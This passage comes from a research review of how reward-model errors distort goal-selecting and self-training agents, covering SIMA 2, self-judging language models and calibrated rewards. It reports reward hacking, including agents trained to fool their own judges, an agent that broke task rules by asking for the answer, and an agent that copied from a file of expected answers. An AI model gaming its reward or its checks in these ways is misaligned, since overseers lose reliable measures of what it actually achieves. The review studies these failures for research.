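Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, another walked back and forth beneath a suspect hiding in a window but didn't jump up to catch them. Hand-written rewards have caused similar loops. An agent in a boat-racing game circled through the same targets without finishing the lap, and a simulated cyclist, rewarded for getting closer to its destination, rode in circles around it.

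These cases resemble the three-state example, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. Rewards for progress don't have to produce loops. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. Roughly, an agent that loses progress also loses the reward it earned for it, so the cyclist would gain nothing by circling.

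### Goals that wrongly count as mastered

An agent with thousands of goals has to decide which to practise. Many agents use learning progress, the change in their chance of reaching a goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as

learning progress on g = Pₙ₊ₖ(g) − Pₙ(g),

where Pₙ(g) is the probability that the policy reaches goal g after n training attempts. The agent can't know its future success rate, so in practice it uses recent progress, Pₙ(g) − Pₙ₋ₖ(g). Many designs take the absolute value, so that a goal also attracts practice when the agent is forgetting how to reach it. The survey by Colas and colleagues traces the idea to the early 1990s, when researchers used it to reward better predictions. From 2007 they began to apply it to skills.

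Progress is close to zero both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it can't reach. This gives selecting goals by progress an advantage over selecting goals of medium difficulty, because an agent can fail at a goal some of the time by chance rather than from a lack of skill. On the slippery grid that Åström and colleagues used, even a perfect policy reached some goals only part of the time. The medium-difficulty rule kept selecting these goals after the agent had nothing left to learn about them.

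Reward errors change the success rate that the agent measures. With p as the true success rate, and t and f again as the shares of successes and failures that the reward model rewards,

measured success rate = f + (t − f) · p.

If t and f stay constant, measured progress is true progress multiplied by t − f. With LMA3's error rates, this factor is 0.82, so if the rates are the same for every goal, the agent's ranking of its goals stays the same on average.

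Ranking goals by measured progress fails when the error rates change during training, which happens when an agent learns to exploit a mistake. Suppose the robot never loads the mug but increasingly leaves it beside the dishwasher, where the reward model usually accepts it. The share of failures that earn a reward rises from 9% to 90%. Measured progress is high during this rise, so the robot practises the goal more. When the measured success rate levels off at 90%, measured progress falls to zero and the robot moves on to other goals. A reward model that misses every success also removes a goal from practice, because measured progress stays at zero and the goal looks impossible.

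Some agents also build new goals from those they have mastered. In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, Bagaria and Schaul (2023) count a goal as mastered when the agent's success rate exceeds 60%. Their agent then joins pairs of mastered goals, so that "get the key" and "reach the door" become "reach the door with the key". Ten mastered goals make 45 pairs, and a goal wrongly marked as mastered would appear in nine of them. If a faulty check lets a robot "master" loading a mug by leaving it beside the dishwasher, the robot might combine this goal with "run the dishwasher" and run the machine empty, which the faulty check would also accept. Bagaria and Schaul avoided this problem because their agent received an exact yes-or-no check for each basic goal.

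The amount of evidence that an agent requires also matters. Take an impossible goal that the agent tries 20 times, with the 9% false positive rate measured for LMA3. If the errors are independent, the probability that the reward model marks the goal as reached at least once is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%.

Across the confidence interval for LMA3's error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 attempts ranges from about 56% to 99%. An agent that stores the first attempt to pass the check, as LMA3 does, would therefore probably store instructions for something that can't be done. Under a 60% rule, the agent would need at least 13 false positives in the same 20 attempts to pass, which has a probability of about one in a billion. But this protection depends on the errors being independent. If the reward model accepts the same wrong outcome every time, the agent can pass either test by repeating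 that outcome.

### Practice time lost to impossible goals

An impossible goal takes up practice time even if the agent never receives a false reward for it. Colas and colleagues tested the effect of such goals by changing how IMAGINE invented them. The standard agent divided its attempts equally between known goals and invented ones, and 80 of its 136 invented goals were unachievable. They compared it with these variants:

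| Invented goals | Success on test goals, compared with inventing none |
|---|---|
| Standard set | Significantly better |
| Half of the standard set | Significantly better |
| Only achievable test goals | About as good as the standard set |
| Standard set plus a random string of words for each unachievable goal ("low precision") | No significant difference |
| Only random strings of words | No significant difference |

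The low-precision agent had all the useful goals of the standard agent, so the extra unachievable goals removed most or all of the measurable benefit. A rough count suggests this happened because a smaller share of its attempts went to achievable goals. If agents pick evenly from their invented goals, that share is about 21% for both the standard agent and the agent with half the set, but 13% for the agent with twice as many unachievable goals.

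Colas and colleagues also measured exploration by counting "interesting interactions", such as bringing water to a plant, over the last 600 attempts, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. For interactions connected with the goals the simulated partner described, the low-precision and random-goal agents explored less than an agent that invented no goals. Colas and colleagues attribute this to time lost on meaningless goals. The experiment varied the goals but not the reward model, so it can't separate the effect of lost time from that of false rewards for impossible goals.

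Impossible goals may do little harm when rewards are exact and the world is small. Åström and colleagues tested an agent in a cliff-walking grid where it could not reach 10 of the 48 squares, but it still quickly learned to reach all the others. They warn that choosing goals at random becomes riskier when the agent can reach only a small fraction of them.

### How the noisy TV problem differs from reward error

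Exploration can also fail when every reward for reaching a goal is correct. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent that seeks novelty finds a screen with endless unpredictable images and keeps watching, because each image is new.

In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) built a simulated world with three rooms and a television that the agent could switch on. The television showed a random picture from a collection of 50,000 and had a 10% chance of changing it at each step. The agents chose their goals from images they had seen and favoured rare ones. About 80% of one agent's goals showed the television switched on. It was nearly impossible for the agent to reach these goals because it couldn't control which picture appeared. It also began to forget what it had learned about the rest of the building.

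The fault here lies in how the agent values novelty or selects goals. A perfect reward model would correctly score nearly every attempt to reproduce a picture as a failure, but the agent would still choose more pictures as goals. In a reward error, by contrast, the score is wrong, and the agent can be drawn to a completely predictable state, such as a mug on a counter.

A rule that favors learning progress also affects the two problems differently. An agent makes no progress at predicting or controlling random pictures, so the rule directs it elsewhere. But the agent can make steady progress at earning a false reward, and the rule will then encourage it to continue. Both problems may occur together if the reward model gives unreliable scores to the unfamiliar pictures on the screen.

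### Goal selection still relies on the reward model

GRIMGEP uses learning progress to keep novelty-seeking agents away from the television. A pretrained object detector converts the images into features, and the method groups similar images into clusters. For each cluster it computes

absolute learning progress = | average score in the earlier half of the record − average score in the later half |.

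The method favours clusters with high progress, then uses the original novelty rule to choose a goal within the selected cluster. This reduced the share of television goals from about 80% to 10% and raised the agent's test score from 0.15 to 0.48. A score of 1 would mean the final view always contained the same objects as the goal image.

Both clustering and learning progress contributed to the improvement. When Kovač and colleagues chose clusters at random instead of by learning progress, the agent still avoided the television but explored less of the building beyond its starting point.

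GRIMGEP computes progress with the agent's own learned reward, which is the distance between image codes. It rescores old attempts with the current reward model, so a change in the model alone isn't mistaken for a change in skill. But if the current model is wrong about a goal, the progress estimate is wrong too.

Even random errors can distort an agent's choice of goals if it estimates progress from few attempts. Suppose it compares two batches of 20 attempts at each goal. With exact rewards, an impossible goal shows no progress because neither batch contains a success. With a 9% false positive rate, the two measured success rates differ by about 7 percentage points on average by chance. Mastered goals show the same fluctuation if the reward model misses 9% of successes. Suppose also that 80% of goals are impossible, 17% are mastered and 3% show a real gain of 30 points. An agent that practises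 each goal in proportion to its absolute measured progress would spend all its time on the 3% if the rewards were exact, but only a little over a tenth of its time on them with these errors.

MAGELLAN could reduce such chance errors by sharing evidence between similar goals. It trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the text of a goal and the starting scene, and compares the current prediction with that of an earlier version of the model. Gaven and colleagues tested it in Little-Zoo, a text world based on Playground, where 80% of the goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores, the hardest task. Among the methods that didn't use goal groups made by experts, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category within 500,000 attempts. A method that used expert groups learned faster, but the experts had already put all the impossible goals into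 one group.

Little-Zoo gave an exact success signal for every attempt. With a learned reward, MAGELLAN would predict the chance of receiving a reward, which may differ from the chance of success. Sharing evidence between goals would average out independent errors but could spread systematic ones. For example, if the reward model wrongly marked "grow the lamp" as achieved, the predictor might also predict a higher chance of reward for growing tables.

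Bagaria and Schaul instead remove implausible goals before the agent chooses among the rest. Their "proto-goals" are candidates, each with its own yes-or-no check, and a candidate has to pass three tests:

1. The agent has observed the goal being reached at least once.
2. The goal is reachable from at least one stored state, with an estimated value above a threshold.
3. The goal is controllable, meaning that a policy that seeks it reaches it more often than a policy that avoids it.

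For the third test, the system estimates V_seek and V_avoid, the discounted chances of meeting the goal under each policy, and removes the goal if

average V_seek − average V_avoid < τ,

where τ is a small threshold. In a grid world with randomly flashing pixels, a simple version of the noisy TV, the test correctly identified the pixels as uncontrollable.

If a learned reward replaced the exact checks, these tests would stop only some errors. A single false positive would satisfy the first test, and at LMA3's error rate, an impossible goal has an 85% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts. The third test would remove goals whose false rewards arrive at random, because the agent would be rewarded equally often whether it sought the goal or avoided it. But if a robot could earn a false reward at will by setting the mug beside the dishwasher, the goal would pass easily, because the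 test measures whether the agent controls the reward, not whether the reward is correct.

*OMNI* (2023) weights tasks by learning progress, then uses a foundation model (a large pretrained model) to judge which of them people would find interesting to learn next. Because this judgement doesn't come from the reward model, it might rule out "grow the lamp" on common sense, however many false rewards the agent had received for it. But the foundation model's prompt lists the tasks that the agent already does well. If a reward error has put loading the mug on that list, nothing in the prompt would lead the foundation model to suggest practising it again.

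### When wrong rewards and impossible goals help

Some wrongly rewarded attempts may still be worth making. IMAGINE's agent tried to grow furniture by bringing it food or water, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. They counted these attempts as exploration, along with attempts to bring supplies to other supplies. Agents that invented impossible goals made more of both kinds of attempt, but the variant restricted to achievable test goals did not.

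These attempts to grow lamps taught the agent no new skill, because lamps never grow. But before trying, the agent had little basis for telling lamps from plants, since nobody had told it that either could grow. The same habit of extending "grow" to new objects also led it to practise growing plants successfully. A rule against pursuing goals it had not yet observed would have excluded "grow green tree" until the agent had grown one by accident.

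This argument supports trying doubtful goals more than it supports rewarding failures. An agent with a perfectly accurate reward can still try to grow a lamp, and it can learn from the lack of reward that it should stop. A false reward may keep the agent trying long enough to find something useful nearby, but it also removes the signal to move on. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can aid exploration if the rewards are low enough not to overstate the value of a partial solution.

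## When a language model sets the tasks and grades them

In LMA3, a language model proposed goals and judged attempts at them, but the agent was little more than a store of action sequences. In newer designs, a large pretrained model is also the agent. A proposer writes a task, the agent attempts it, and a judge scores a record of the attempt. The agent then trains on the scored record. No human has to label the attempts, so the loop can run in a game or a kitchen that is new to all three. But the proposer, agent and judge are often versions of the same model, in which case they may make errors on the same tasks.

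### How shared blind spots reinforce errors

Suppose the agent and the judge each misunderstand 10% of tasks. If their misunderstandings are independent, both misunderstand the same task only 1% of the time, so the judge can catch most of the agent's mistakes. If the two are copies of one model and misunderstand the same tasks in the same way, the judge catches none of them.

Suppose the shared model treats a mug on the open dishwasher door as a mug in the dishwasher. The kitchen robot leaves the mug on the door, the judge accepts this, and training makes the robot do it more reliably. The proposer's record then lists loading a mug as a mastered skill, so the proposer sets a harder task, such as loading all the mugs, and the error carries over. No one compares the result with a correct judgement at any point.

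A proposer can also fail to set the tasks that would expose an error. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, choose its own tasks in a folder of files. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training data. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded finishing it. These observations were informal, and the experiment involved no training or learned judge. A judge would probably score such familiar tasks quite accurately, so choosing them may keep reward errors low, but only by keeping the agent away from new goals.

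### How SIMA 2 trains itself

Google DeepMind gave all three roles to Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent is a small Gemini model, fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing 3D games. It receives the screen image and a written instruction, and it outputs keyboard and mouse actions. In an unfamiliar world, it improves through this loop:

1. A Gemini task setter watches the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from where it is. The task setter can also receive earlier scores and return to skills on which the agent is weak.
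2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, so unnecessary actions lower the score.
4. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
5. The attempt and its score join a dataset, the agent trains on this dataset, and the loop starts again.

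The researchers wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts, where a person had chosen the better attempt in each pair. These comparisons can show whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold. If people prefer a mug in the dishwasher to a mug beside it, a judge that scores the two at 90 and 60 agrees with them, yet it counts both as successes.

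Calibration on a small set can also overstate a judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for agents that looked for defects in code. After tuning on 15 directories, the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time. The rubric for SIMA 2 may hold up better, but Google DeepMind reported no similar test of it on fresh attempts.

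#### Results in ASKA and Genie 3

The researchers first tested the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not seen in earlier training. To study improvement separately from task setting, they began with a fixed list of tasks written by people, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of training, it scored 50 or more on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

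The researchers then added the task setter and told it to concentrate on skills that advance the game. The agent had struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter focused on that skill. In a test, a person guided the agent through the technology tree, the order in which players must make items to unlock others. The self-trained agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

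A third experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. The agent trained in photorealistic urban scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included walking to a red mushroom.

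#### Who measured the gains

| Result | Measured by |
|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA: all above 50 | The Gemini reward model that also supplied the training scores |
| Technology tree in ASKA: a shelter within an hour | Progress in the game, with a person giving the instructions |
| Genie 3: higher scores on most test tasks | Apparently the same Gemini reward model |

On the fixed tasks, the agent trained on the same kind of score that the researchers used to report its progress, so a rising score could come from better play, exploiting the judge's errors, or both. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because the agent had trained on a rubric that penalises unnecessary actions and the people had not. It could therefore outscore them without completing more tasks.

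The Genie 3 test shows that the gains carried over to new scenery. But if the agent had learned behavior in city streets that the judge scored too highly, the judge might have made the same error in a forest.

Progress through the technology tree is better evidence, because whether a shelter exists in the game doesn't depend on the reward model's output. It rules out the worst case, seen on the Assemble-Nut task, where the reward rose but the robot never succeeded. But it covers only a few skills and can't show how often the reward model was wrong. Google DeepMind tested the original agent in ASKA with programs that detect success from on-screen text, but reported no such score for the self-trained agent. SIMA 2 therefore did learn real skills from its own tasks and scores, but the size of its gains on the fixed tasks and in Genie 3 remains uncertain.

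### Learning from a model's own mistakes

Wrong rewards may be especially easy to earn when they match mistakes that the agent already makes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using an answer key made of wrong answers that the same model had given before training. An earlier study had reported that a key like this worked almost as well as a correct one, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and repeated the experiment.

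With the wrong key, the model earned 149% more reward during training than with a correct key, but its accuracy on new problems was 8% to 10% lower. The model had been likely to give these wrong answers from the start, so it soon matched the key, and training did little to push it toward other answers. Its outputs were also less varied, with entropy 9% lower on average. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training. They call this a confirmation bias loop.

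A key of random numbers did even more damage, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model. But a model can seldom guess a random number between 1 and 1,000, so an observer could at least tell from the low reward that something was wrong. With a key made from the model's own mistakes, the reward looked better than in healthy training.

This is evidence by analogy, because the problems and the answer key were fixed and no model proposed tasks or judged answers. Every label in the main experiment was also wrong, whereas a self-grading agent would get many labels right. The harm in Zhu and Kang's tests shrank with the share of wrong labels, from a 9.8% loss of accuracy when all were wrong to 1.5% when a tenth were. But an answer key stays the same during training, while an agent that practises against a judge can keep finding new answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

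#### When the same model answers and judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a loop with a real judge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem first. Zhou then compared its answers with an answer key that neither the agent nor the judge received.

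| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted (f) | 65% | 91% |
| t − f | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The first two rows average three training runs, and the last two come from one of those runs. As before, t is the share of successes that the judge rewards. An agent improves as long as t − f is positive if errors are random, but here they were not, and training drove t − f almost to zero.

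When Zhou showed the new wrong answers to the original judge, it accepted far more of them than it had of the earlier ones, so the change was in the answers. The new ones were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control experiment, the model trained on exact matches with a correct answer key. Its accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy.

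Judges from other companies made many of the same mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the agent was trained and 57% afterwards, while Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 76% to 92%. Even when Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Training the agent against all three judges together made it better at fooling all three.

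Shared errors limit what voting can do. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, a system for agents that operate computer screens, which queries its judge several times and counts a success only if every answer agrees. This removes occasional mistakes, but repeated queries to one model probably share even more errors than Zhou's three models did.

New goals are the most exposed to this problem. If p is the agent's true success rate,

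acceptance rate − p = (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − p.

The first term counts failures that the judge accepts, and the second counts successes that it rejects. The judge can overstate success by up to 99 percentage points for a goal that the agent reaches 1% of the time, but by at most 10 points for one that it reaches 90% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, their accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

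The inflation does not always occur, even at low accuracy. With Gemma 3 12B as both agent and judge, it appeared in three of five training runs. Zhou also found that having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's prevents most of the inflation. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful.

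Having the judge write its own answer first worked because it could solve 93% of these problems when it could reason before answering. A much smaller judge did worse with this method on programming tasks, since most of its own solutions were wrong. Household goals have no single answer to write in advance, so the nearest equivalent may be D&A, in which the judge first describes what success would look like.

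### An audit of judged successes

Errors can be rare when the judge has better information. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on ten groups of text tasks they designed. In four of these, including twenty questions and a murder mystery, GPT-4o-mini played the other side and announced when the agent had succeeded. GPT-4o-mini then checked each success in a separate conversation.

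The researchers read 200 randomly chosen attempts that had passed this check and found that 3 (1.5%) were hacked. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 4%. In one example, the agent had to guess a city by asking about its features. It asked for the name and got it, which the rules forbade, and the checking model missed the violation.

This is reassuring, but the judge's task was easy because its prompt contained the name of the city or the murderer. No such answer key exists for a goal that an agent has just invented. The 1.5% is also the share of accepted attempts that were failures, so it depends on how often the agent actually succeeds. If half of all attempts succeeded, a failure would be about one sixty-fifth as likely to pass as a success. If the same judge graded a goal that the agent reaches 1% of the time, about 60% of the accepted attempts would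 be failures.

The audit covered only accepted attempts, so it could not detect false negatives. Tajwar and colleagues noticed some elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini frequently treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities, a mistake they never saw the larger GPT-4o make.

### Success checks written as code

A language model can write a program that checks for success, so no model has to judge each attempt. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents tasks for a simulated wheeled robot. One language model describes a task, and another writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate success check. The robot trains on the reward, and the check then determines whether it has learned the task. The system adds learned tasks to an archive, which it uses to propose the next task.

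Faldor and colleagues first tried vision-language models as judges, but in 2024 these were not accurate enough. Code can read the exact position of every object in the simulator and returns the same result every time. Keeping the check separate from the reward also helps. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on speed while the check tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. A robot that earned the speed reward without getting anywhere would fail the check. The check still influences later training, however, because training on a new task starts from a policy that passed the check on a similar task.

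The success check is less independent of the reward function when one model writes both. One of the published programs describes a building site where the robot has to put bricks, metal scraps and planks into the right bins and return to its starting point. A piece counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece then touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. A robot that pushed every piece against the side of its bin and drove back would pass, because the success check uses the same list of placed pieces that the reward function fills in. Faldor and colleagues generated this task in a run without any training, so no robot could have exploited the error.

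In one study, 50 participants agreed with the success checks 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, but it suggests that a program with exact data about the world can still misjudge success if it tests for the wrong thing. People can read and correct such a program, but in a real kitchen it would have only camera images.

### Exploring first and naming the task afterwards

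Some designs reduce the need for a judge by having a model act first and write the task afterwards. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EXIF, which uses two language models called Alice and Bob. Alice explores without a specific goal, then writes an instruction that describes what it did. Bob learns to imitate Alice's actions when given that instruction. Alice then reviews Bob's performance and explores again, looking for skills that Bob lacks.

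This is hindsight relabelling with a language model. Every correctly described task is achievable, because Alice has just done it. Bob needs no reward to learn it. Yang and colleagues tested the method in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in the game Crafter. They compared it with a method in which Alice proposed tasks before trying them. Alice was GPT-4o and Bob was Qwen2.5-7B. All three training methods used the same number of recorded attempts.

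| Training | WebShop score | WebShop success rate | Crafter skills learned (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 5.0% | 9 |
| Tasks proposed first | 38.6 | 6.6% | 10 |
| Exploration first | 42.1 | 6.6% | 11 |
| Exploration first, with feedback (EXIF) | 52.6 | 12.4% | 15 |

The environments' own rules determined these scores, so they don't depend on a learned judge, as SIMA 2's scores on its fixed tasks do. Exploring first made only a small difference by itself. The 3.5-point gap in WebShop is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and the success rate was the same. Most of the advantage came from the feedback. In WebShop, the feedback used the shop's true reward to select successes and failures for Alice to study. In Crafter, Alice reviewed Bob's attempts without a true reward, and EXIF still did best.

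EXIF can still learn from wrong labels. If Alice buys a blue shirt and describes it as red, Bob learns to buy blue shirts when someone asks for red ones. But Bob copies a fixed set of examples instead of searching for whatever scores highest, so he is less likely to seek out such errors and multiply them. Copying also limits Bob to learning what Alice happens to do. If she never freezes water, she will never write the instruction "make ice" for him to learn from.

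### When self-training keeps improving

Self-training can keep improving a model over several rounds. Over four rounds of EXIF, a version of Bob built on Llama 3.1 8B raised its WebShop score from 2.0 to 53.7. Yang and colleagues also report notable gains when the same model served as both Alice and Bob. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Simonds and colleagues in which a language model improved by training on rewards it gave itself. Zhou's own results suggest that such training is safest when the model is already right most of the time.

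A fixed judge may eventually limit the agent, because the agent can't learn distinctions that the judge doesn't make. *J-Zero* (2026) therefore trains the judge together with a "challenger" that writes tasks and a "solver" that answers them. The challenger learns to write tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores, and the solver learns to raise those scores. The judge then learns from pairs of better and worse answers produced during this training.

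Rewarding the proposer when the agent scores low gives it a questionable incentive, because a low score may mean that the task is usefully hard, that it is impossible, or that the judge can't recognise a success. In a kitchen, the proposer could lower a robot's score by asking it to grow a lamp, which is impossible, or to put a blue mug in the dishwasher when the judge never recognises that mug. Updating the judge could correct the error with the mug, but only if the new pairs contain evidence that the mug was in the dishwasher.

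Impossible tasks can help detect false successes, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* illustrates by accident. One of its agents was copying from a file of expected answers it had found. The researchers discovered this because the agent passed a test case that no agent could pass honestly. An autotelic agent's impossible goals could also reveal errors in its rewards. A lamp can't grow, so any reward for growing one is false. If the measured success rate on that goal starts to rise, the reward model must be making mistakes. This check requires someone to know that the goal is impossible, but nobody has to label any attempts.

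## Making the reward more reliable before the agent trains on it

Engineers can remove some reward errors before the agent can exploit them. They can make the reward model stricter, give it better instructions, or test it on attempts whose outcome they already know. A stricter model usually misses more real successes, which matters most for a goal that the agent seldom reaches.

### Rewarding only exact matches

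The strictest reward is the exact match that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, which pays +1 for a match with the goal observation and −1 otherwise. Hindsight relabelling supplies the matches. For each stored step, the algorithm picks a goal in one of three ways:

- With a probability of 45%, it uses the observation that the step led to, so the reward is certain to be +1.
- With a probability of 45%, it uses an observation from later in the same attempt. The reward is then almost always −1, but these examples teach the agent how to approach a goal from further away.
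- With a probability of 10%, it keeps the original goal, again almost always for −1.

Some of the −1 rewards are false negatives, for example when the later image shows the mug a millimetre from where it is now. Lin and colleagues therefore drop a step from training if the agent's value estimate is too high for a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.98, reaching the goal and staying there is worth 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, while a step before the goal is reached is worth at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48. They set the cut-off at 49, halfway between the two. The filter depends on accurate value estimates, so they started these low to avoid throwing away useful data early in training.

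In simulation, agents that trained on camera images with this reward ended up nearly as close to their goals as agents that trained on the true reward. The hardest task was to push a 15-link rope into a target shape with three pushes. Agents with learned rewards, including rewards based on distances between image codes, failed to do this with reasonable accuracy. A real robot arm learned to move to positions shown in images. Each experiment used only two training runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

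The missed successes slow the robot down. Suppose the robot needs *t* steps to reach the nearest state that counts as a success, and at most *d* steps to get from any such state to any other. Lin and colleagues prove that the best policy under the exact-match reward reaches a successful state within *t + d* steps. If the nearest free place in the dishwasher rack is 20 steps away, and moving the mug between two places takes up to 8, the robot needs at most 28. The guarantee is much weaker for "tidy the kitchen", because the goal image shows one tidy arrangement out of thousands and *d* includes the time to rearrange everything.

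The method also assumes that an image determines the state. A closed dishwasher looks the same with or without a mug inside, so a robot meant to put the mug in could match the goal image exactly, and be rewarded, by closing an empty dishwasher.

### Requiring more confidence from the judge

A vision-language model (VLM) assigns a probability to each possible answer, so engineers can make it stricter about what counts as success by requiring a minimum probability. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on labelled robot attempts and asked it whether the robot had completed the task. They counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. To test this rule, they labelled 40 attempts by hand.

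| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised the share of accepted attempts that were real successes from 65% to 83%. But it also made the judge miss more than half of the successes, up from about a third.

Even with the threshold, most rewards for a new goal would be false. If the kitchen robot reaches a goal in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the plain answer would produce about 14 correct rewards and 436 false ones, while the threshold would produce about 9 correct and 109 false. The threshold's false positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 18 failures, 2 of which were judged successes. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 33%.

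Guo and colleagues could tolerate a judge that missed some successes because they could easily simulate more attempts. They used a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show if it carried out a series of actions. In each of two rounds, they generated 500 simulated attempts for each type of task, kept those that the judge accepted, and trained the robot to copy them along with its real successes. Its average success rate on five types of task, such as scooping snacks into a bowl and wiping a whiteboard, rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it copied only real successes. They did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the stricter judge.

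Imagined attempts also bring an error that no threshold can remove, because the video may show a success that would not have happened. Guo and colleagues replayed the actions from 20 failed real interactions in a video model. When the model had been fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of them succeeding, so even a judge that scored its videos perfectly would have accepted all 11. After they also trained it on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it showed only one succeeding.

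With real video, too, a threshold removes only the false positives that the judge is unsure about. If the judge is 95% confident that a mug on the open dishwasher door is in the dishwasher, the robot still gets its reward.

### BiMI, a calibrated reward that shrinks with frequency

Huang and colleagues collected trajectories paired with instructions they were known to match, scored each pair with the reward model, and set their threshold q̂ so that at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs would pass. With 100 known successes and α = 0.1, the threshold is near the tenth-lowest score. The reward model should then miss at most about 10% of the agent's successes, as long as they resemble the known ones.

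This calibration limits false negatives but guarantees nothing about false positives, because it uses no failures. If failures often score as high as successes, many of them will pass. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) also sets the threshold on held-out successes, but then measures the false positive rate on separate failures and near misses.

Above the threshold, Huang and colleagues' reward model pays +1, and only once. Earlier methods went on paying while the score stayed high, up to a cap, which let an agent collect a false reward again and again. The single payment is the "Bi" (binary) part of their reward, BiMI. The "MI" part, for mutual information, reduces the payment for any instruction that seems to be fulfilled too often. The full formula is

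r(τ, l) = max( 1[score(τ, l) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 ).

The bracket equals 1 if the trajectory τ passes the threshold for instruction *l* and 0 otherwise. The penalty p(l) is the share of time steps at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled, measured on attempts by the previous version of the policy. BiMI's penalty therefore changes during training, although its threshold stays fixed. If the model classifies "the mug is in the dishwasher" as fulfilled on 70% of steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.3. For an instruction classified as fulfilled on 2% of steps, the reward is still 0.98.

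Huang and colleagues applied BiMI to Pixl2R and ELLM-, the two reward models from their earlier comparison:

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
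| Pixl2R, full BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, threshold and single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

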